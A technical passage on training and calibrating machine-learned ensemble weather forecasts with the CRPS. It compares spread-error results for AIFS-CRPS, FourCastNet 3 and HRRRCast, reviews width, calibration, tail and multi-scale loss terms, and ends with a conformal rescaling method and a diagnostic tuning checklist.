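
Older machine-learned ensembles tended to have too little spread. They combined models trained on squared error, which, unlike the CRPS, does not reward spread.

In AIFS-CRPS, Lang and colleagues feed random noise into the network's internal layers, and the network learns to turn it into differences between ensemble members. During training, all members start from the same estimate of the past atmosphere. The almost fair CRPS scores their six-hour forecasts against the single estimate for that time, and later training stages chain six-hour steps into forecasts up to 72 hours ahead.

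Lang and colleagues tested 50-member forecasts from February to September 2024. AIFS-CRPS scored 5–20% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most upper-air variables. Outside the tropics, its spread was larger than its error for a range of variables, most visibly for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, about 5.5 km up.

This excess spread probably came from the initial states rather than the loss. The 50 members started from the physics-based ensemble's initial states, which include perturbations that ECMWF adds to make that ensemble more reliable. AIFS-CRPS has much smaller errors and probably does not need them. The network had also learned from single starting states, so its noise may already have represented some of the uncertainty in the initial state. In first tests, changing the perturbation amplitude improved the match between spread and error. For total precipitation,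 AIFS-CRPS probably had too little spread. It lost its lead over the physics-based ensemble after about eight days, and Lang and colleagues suspect that its smaller spread was the reason.

NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 also generates members from noise, which it draws from eight random processes with different length scales. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *FourCastNet 3*, trained it in three stages:

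| Stage | Estimator | Members | Forecast steps chained | Training updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Standard | 16 | 1 | 208,320 |
| Second | Fair | 2 | 4 | 5,040 |
| Last | Fair | 4 | 8 | 4,380 |

Training began with the standard estimator because the fair one occasionally made early training unstable, and it used 16 members to limit the standard estimator's bias. The later switch to the fair score matters because, for independent normal members, the standard score with 16 members is still best when the spread is 89% of the correct value.

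In 50-member forecasts for 2020, the spread-error ratio was close to 1. The ensemble had slightly too much spread up to 24 hours ahead and too little after that, and its rank histogram gradually flattened at longer lead times. Its CRPS was better than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and nearly as good as GenCast's.

The last training stage may cause excess spread. Bonev and colleagues paired the ensemble members and gave the second member of each pair the first one's noise with the sign reversed. This makes the paired members dependent, so the fair score is no longer strictly fair. If the network responded linearly to the noise, four normally distributed members would score best with 36% too much spread. The measured excess was much smaller and short-lived, perhaps because this stage was short and used a low learning rate.

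The most direct comparison of training methods is in *Towards Operational Data-Driven Regional Weather Forecasting* (Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. It compares HRRRCast, a diffusion model that forecasts weather over the United States on a 3 km grid, with a separate model trained without diffusion, using the almost fair CRPS and two ensemble members. In ten-member forecasts, the CRPS-trained model's spread-error ratio was closer to 1 for most variables and lead times, while the diffusion ensemble consistently had too little spread.

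Both models had too little spread for radar reflectivity and hourly precipitation, the variables that matter most for storms. Heavy rain is rare at any one place, and the CRPS penalizes a forecast very little for leaving out a rare event, such as the flood in the earlier example. Carpenter and colleagues still prefer the diffusion model for storm forecasting because it produces sharper and more coherent storms.

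HRRRCast is another example of a model with a good CRPS but too little spread. Carpenter and colleagues compared it with HREF, an operational ensemble of several physics-based models, on three-hour rainfall from late July to early October 2026. HREF had too much spread and HRRRCast far too little, yet HRRRCast had the better CRPS. Its error was 9% smaller. If errors were normal, that difference would be enough for a forecast with less than half the spread it needs to match the CRPS of a calibrated forecast with the larger error. HREF's probabilities were more reliable for light and moderate rain, and HRRRCast's for the heaviest.

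### Charging for interval width

Baran and Mihalina deliberately pushed training towards narrower forecasts. They argued that statistical correction makes intervals too wide, and that a charge for width would force the network to place the mean better. Their loss is

CRPS + α × width,

where the width is that of the central 96.15% interval and α is 0.006. This is the interval that the range of a calibrated 51-member ensemble should represent. The networks output a normal distribution for the temperature at each of 122 European stations, up to five days ahead. Each cell below gives the 2018 result without the charge and then with it.

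| Network | Width (°C) | Coverage | CRPS (°C) | Error of mean (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, all stations | 6.98, 6.11 | 93.6%, 91.4% | 1.020, 0.993 | 1.848, 1.847 |
| Larger, all stations | 6.61, 5.96 | 94.4%, 92.2% | 0.949, 0.943 | 1.758, 1.757 |
| One per lead time | 6.63, 6.09 | 94.1%, 92.2% | 0.965, 0.964 | 1.813, 1.811 |
| Retrained daily on 40 days | 7.87, 7.08 | 96.2%, 94.5% | 1.009, 1.004 | 1.957, 1.903 |
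| One per station | 6.56, 6.00 | 93.6%, 91.7% | 0.957, 0.956 | 1.769, 1.765 |

The intervals narrowed by 8.2–12.5% and no average CRPS got worse. The share of outcomes outside the intervals rose by 30–46%, although Baran and Mihalina describe the loss of coverage as slight, at about 2% in relative terms. Four of the five networks already had too little coverage before the penalty.

Most of the narrowing does not require a more accurate mean. The interval is 4.14 standard deviations wide, so the penalty is 0.025σ, which offsets about 4% of the CRPS's reward for spread. For unbiased normal forecasts with a fixed error, the best spread then falls to 92% of the correct value, while the CRPS rises by only 0.2%. A developer would therefore expect intervals about 8% narrower even if the mean did not change.

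The means did move, by 0.10–0.25 °C on average, and Baran and Mihalina presume that they moved closer to the observations. The root-mean-square errors give little support for this, falling by less than 0.3% in four of the five networks. Only the network retrained every day improved clearly, by 2.8%.

The CRPS gains probably have more to do with incomplete training. In four of the five cases, the network with the penalty also had a lower CRPS on the training data, which would be impossible if the original network had already reached the lowest possible training CRPS. The penalty may have usefully helped the optimiser get past a poor solution, but longer training or different starting values might do the same without reducing coverage. A simple control would multiply the original network's standard deviations by 0.9 and leave its means unchanged. If the CRPS barely changed, the flatness of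 the score near its minimum would explain most of the result.

### Adding a calibration penalty

The opposite approach is to charge for miscalibration. Wilks proposed adding a measure of it to the training loss. Wessel and colleagues use

average CRPS + γ × (1/n) Σ |z₍ᵢ₎ − i/n|,

where z₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest of the n PIT values. If the PIT values are uniform, the i-th smallest should be close to i/n. The developer sets the weight γ.

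This penalty directly addresses the weak control of spread. For unbiased normal forecasts evaluated over many cases, it equals |¼ − arctan(s)/π|, where s is the spread-error ratio. The penalty is 0.017 when the spread is a tenth too small and 0.035 when it is a fifth too small. It grows in proportion to the shortfall, whereas the excess CRPS grows with the square of the shortfall.

Wessel and colleagues tested the penalty on three-day forecasts of wind speed at 124 stations, using the UK Met Office's ensemble as input. They trained a linear model, a neural network that outputs the same kind of distribution, and a generative network that outputs 250 samples. With γ = 5, the penalty reduced the miscalibration measure on new data by 17% for the linear model, 41% for the neural network and 15% for the generative network. The average CRPS worsened by 0.3%, 0.1% and 0.02%, in the same order.

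If a model can produce the true distribution, the penalty does not change which forecast is best, since the true distribution has uniform PIT values. But the penalty does not measure how informative a forecast is, so a climatological forecast can also bring it to zero. It is also noisy in small samples. With 100 cases, even a perfectly calibrated forecast has an average penalty of about 0.03, nearly as much as a forecast whose spread is a fifth too small. Developers therefore need to compute it over many cases at once. In the linear model, larger values of γ improved calibration only on the training data.

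Bandy, Camporeale and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate and Reliable Uncertainty Estimates for Deterministic Predictions*, develop a related method called ACCRUE. It starts from a model that gives single predictions and trains a network to state the uncertainty around each one. The loss is

β × average CRPS + (1 − β) × reliability score.

The reliability score divides each error by the forecast's standard deviation, then integrates the squared gap between the distribution of these standardised errors and the expected normal distribution. When errors are normal, the score is 0.065 for a forecast with half the right spread and 0.032 for one with double. It penalises too little spread more heavily than too much, while the CRPS does the opposite, and it grows without limit as the spread shrinks to zero. But because it squares the gap, it is as flat near the right spread as the CRPS.

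Its main benefit is protection against overfitting. A network that memorised its training cases could set each stated standard deviation to 1.2 times that case's absolute error. If the errors were normally distributed, this would lower the training CRPS by 16% compared with the correct constant standard deviation. But every PIT value would be either 0.20 or 0.80, and the reliability score would rise.

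The weight β is difficult to set. The original rule is meant to balance the two terms by using the smallest value each could take. The smallest possible reliability score shrinks rapidly as the number of cases grows, and is already below 0.0001 for 100 normal errors. If the CRPS is around 1, β is then so small that accuracy hardly affects the loss, and Bandy and colleagues warn that a loss based on reliability alone could underfit. For their new version, which allows skewed distributions, they try values of β from 0.1 to 0.9 and keep the one with the smallest √(CRPS² + reliability²) on the training data. That choice depends on the units of the CRPS. It also cannot detect overfitting, so choosing β on held-out data would be safer.

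The new version also computes the reliability score from PIT values, which limits the penalty. An unbiased forecast that collapses to a single value has a reliability score of only 1/12.

### Penalties aimed at extremes

A forecast can have a flat PIT histogram and still predict extremes poorly. Wessel and colleagues trained their neural network 100 times from different random starting points. The 100 versions had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but the CRPS constrained the tail of the forecast so weakly that some versions were reasonably calibrated for strong winds and others severely miscalibrated.

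Their tail penalty covers both how often an extreme occurs and how severe it is. It works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold t. They used 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5% of the training observations exceeded.
2. Divide the number of outcomes above t by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. Call this ratio O. If 25 outcomes exceeded t and the forecasts implied 20, O is 1.25.
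3. For each outcome y above t, compute z = (F(y) − F(t))/(1 − F(t)), its PIT value within the tail.
4. Sort these values and average |O × z₍ᵢ₎ − i/n|, where n is now the number of outcomes above t.

Step 2 is essential. When Wessel and colleagues penalised only the shape of the tail, the forecasts became much worse by every other measure.

They also tried a simpler alternative, the CRPS plus γ times the threshold-weighted CRPS for values above t. With γ = 5, this sum weights errors at thresholds above 12.5 metres per second six times as heavily as errors at lower thresholds. It is still strictly proper. The table shows how each addition changed the results on new data, and a plus sign means an improvement.

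| Model | Added term | CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail penalty | −4.8% | −187% | +65% |
| Linear | Weighted CRPS | −0.1% | −14% | +45% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | −0.1% | −16% | +2% |
| Neural network | Weighted CRPS | −0.1% | +10% | +49% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | −1.0% | −42% | +57% |
| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | −0.2% | +1% | +49% |

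The figure of −187% looks worse than it is because the linear model's overall calibration was good to begin with. In absolute terms, its tail calibration improved by more than its overall calibration worsened. The weighted CRPS is still the better first choice, because it gave most of the benefit in all three models and made forecasts of ordinary cases only very slightly worse. The tail penalty adds noise to the training, so it can do harm when a model already forecasts extremes well.

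The ordinary calibration penalty does not replace either, because it made tail calibration 10% worse in the linear model and 59% worse in the neural network, and improved it only in the generative model.

Weighting outcomes, unlike weighting thresholds, changes which forecast is best. If the loss were multiplied by three whenever a flood occurred, the best stated probability for the street with a 1% chance of a flood would become 2.9%. HRRRCast's diffusion training uses such weights for heavy rain and strong reflectivity. Carpenter and colleagues limited them to a factor of three because a factor of five made the distribution of reflectivity less realistic.

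### Scoring several spatial scales

The CRPS at each point does not measure correlations between locations, so an ensemble that scores well at every point can still have far too little spread for a regional average. Suppose temperature errors at 100 neighbouring points each have a standard deviation of 2 °C and are perfectly correlated. The error of their average then also has a standard deviation of 2 °C. If the ensemble has the right spread at each point but its values vary independently between points, its forecast of the average has a standard deviation of only 0.2 °C.

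One remedy is to score the forecast at several scales. In *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) describe a multi-scale loss that first smooths each field by different amounts. If D₁ smooths most strongly and later operators smooth less, a field x splits into the bands

D₁x, D₂x − D₁x, D₃x − D₂x, …

The last band is what remains after the weakest smoothing. The loss is a weighted sum of the CRPS in each band. In the example, the broadest band would contain the regional average, so the missing spread would raise the loss.

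Bonev and colleagues instead represent each field as a sum of waves of different lengths and add the CRPS of every wave's coefficient to the CRPS at each point. At each wavelength, the strength of FourCastNet 3's weather patterns 15 days into the forecast was within about 20% of that in the reference data. They credit both the loss and the network's design, so the result does not show how much the loss alone contributed.

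Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield ran a more controlled test by training versions of AIFS-CRPS on different losses. Forecast skill was broadly similar whether the loss was the CRPS, an energy score over the whole globe or an energy score over small neighbourhoods. The neighbourhood version did somewhat better in the tropics and the global version somewhat worse. In a second set of experiments, every loss that explicitly included scale produced more realistic variation across scales.

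The main drawback is that developers have to choose a weight for each scale, and those weights probably caused the largest differences between the versions. A neighbourhood score may also miss wrong correlations over long distances, so the researchers added a tenth of the global energy score to it. A score that uses only the strength of each wave does not measure whether the wave is in the right place.

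### Correcting the spread after training

Developers can also leave the training alone and adjust the finished forecasts. Conformal prediction does this with past errors and guarantees coverage without assuming a particular distribution. A simple version for ensembles has four steps:

1. Set aside n cases that played no part in training.
2. For each case, divide the absolute error of the ensemble mean by the ensemble's standard deviation.
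3. Sort the results. For 90% intervals, take the one in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, and call it q. With 99 cases, this is the 90th smallest.
4. For each new forecast, issue the ensemble mean plus or minus q standard deviations.

If the ensemble has half the spread it needs and its errors are normal, q will be about 3.29 instead of 1.645, and the intervals will double in width. The new intervals contain the outcome at least 90% of the time on average, provided the new case is exchangeable with the cases set aside, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. Weather data meet this condition only approximately because seasons change and weather services upgrade their models, so developers should use recent cases and repeat the calculation regularly.

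Forecasters can correct the whole ensemble by multiplying each member's distance from the mean by q/1.645. For an unbiased normal forecast with 80% of the right spread, this improves the CRPS by about 1% and raises the coverage of the 90% interval from 81% to 90%. The adjustment makes the members depend on each other, so the fair score can be misleading when the corrected ensemble is small.

The method cannot restore information that the ensemble lacks. In the earlier example of settled and unsettled days, if the stated spread never changes, the corrected 90% intervals extend about 3.8 °C either side of the mean. They contain nearly every outcome on settled days but only 80% on unsettled days. If an ensemble has no spread, step 2 divides by zero, so the developer has to use the errors themselves, which gives every forecast the same width. Rescaling also does not change the correlations between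 locations.

### A tuning procedure

For most ensembles, the following order works well.

1. Train independent members on the fair or almost fair CRPS. If the fair score is unstable at first, start with the standard score and many members, then switch. Add the threshold-weighted CRPS if extremes matter and a multi-scale term if regional totals matter.
2. Record the error term and the spread term separately during training, on cases that the network doesn't learn from. The total can fall while the spread term shrinks.
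3. Remove the average bias for each variable, lead time and region before judging the spread. Estimate the bias on other cases, such as an earlier year.
4. Compute the spread-error ratio, multiplied by √((M + 1)/M) for M members, as Bonev and colleagues do. Without this factor, a calibrated ten-member ensemble has a ratio of 0.95 and looks slightly too narrow.
5. Check coverage and the rank histogram separately for each variable and lead time. If the ratio is 1.25 on the first day and 0.8 on the fifth, the 90% intervals contain 96% and 81% of outcomes. The two together average 89%, which looks fine.

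These checks are more sensitive than the score. If a forecast's spread is a tenth too small, its expected CRPS barely changes, but the coverage of its 90% interval falls to 86%. With 400 independent cases, the standard error of that coverage is about 1.5 percentage points, so the four-point shortfall will usually be detectable. Cases from neighbouring stations and consecutive days are not independent, so real records need more than 400.

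The pattern of the fault often suggests its cause.

| Sign on held-out cases | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Spread term falls towards zero | Collapse, often because the noise has little effect on the output | Check the spread term in the code and how the noise enters the network |
| Right spread on training cases, too little on new ones | Overfitting | More data, earlier stopping or a calibration penalty |
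| Too little spread after training with few members | Standard estimator | Fair or almost fair CRPS |
| Too much spread once the bias is gone | The model widened its forecasts to cover its bias | Correct the bias, then retrain or rescale |
| Too much spread mainly at short lead times | Initial perturbations too large | Smaller perturbations |
| Right spread at each point, too little for regional averages | Wrong correlations | Multi-scale loss |
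| Right coverage overall, but extremes more frequent than forecast | Tail too light | Threshold-weighted CRPS |

If the spread is wrong by a similar factor everywhere, rescaling the finished ensemble takes less computation than retraining the model. The developer should estimate that factor on one set of held-out cases and check the coverage on another. A developer who has tried several losses also needs to test the chosen forecast on a final period that wasn't used to choose between them.
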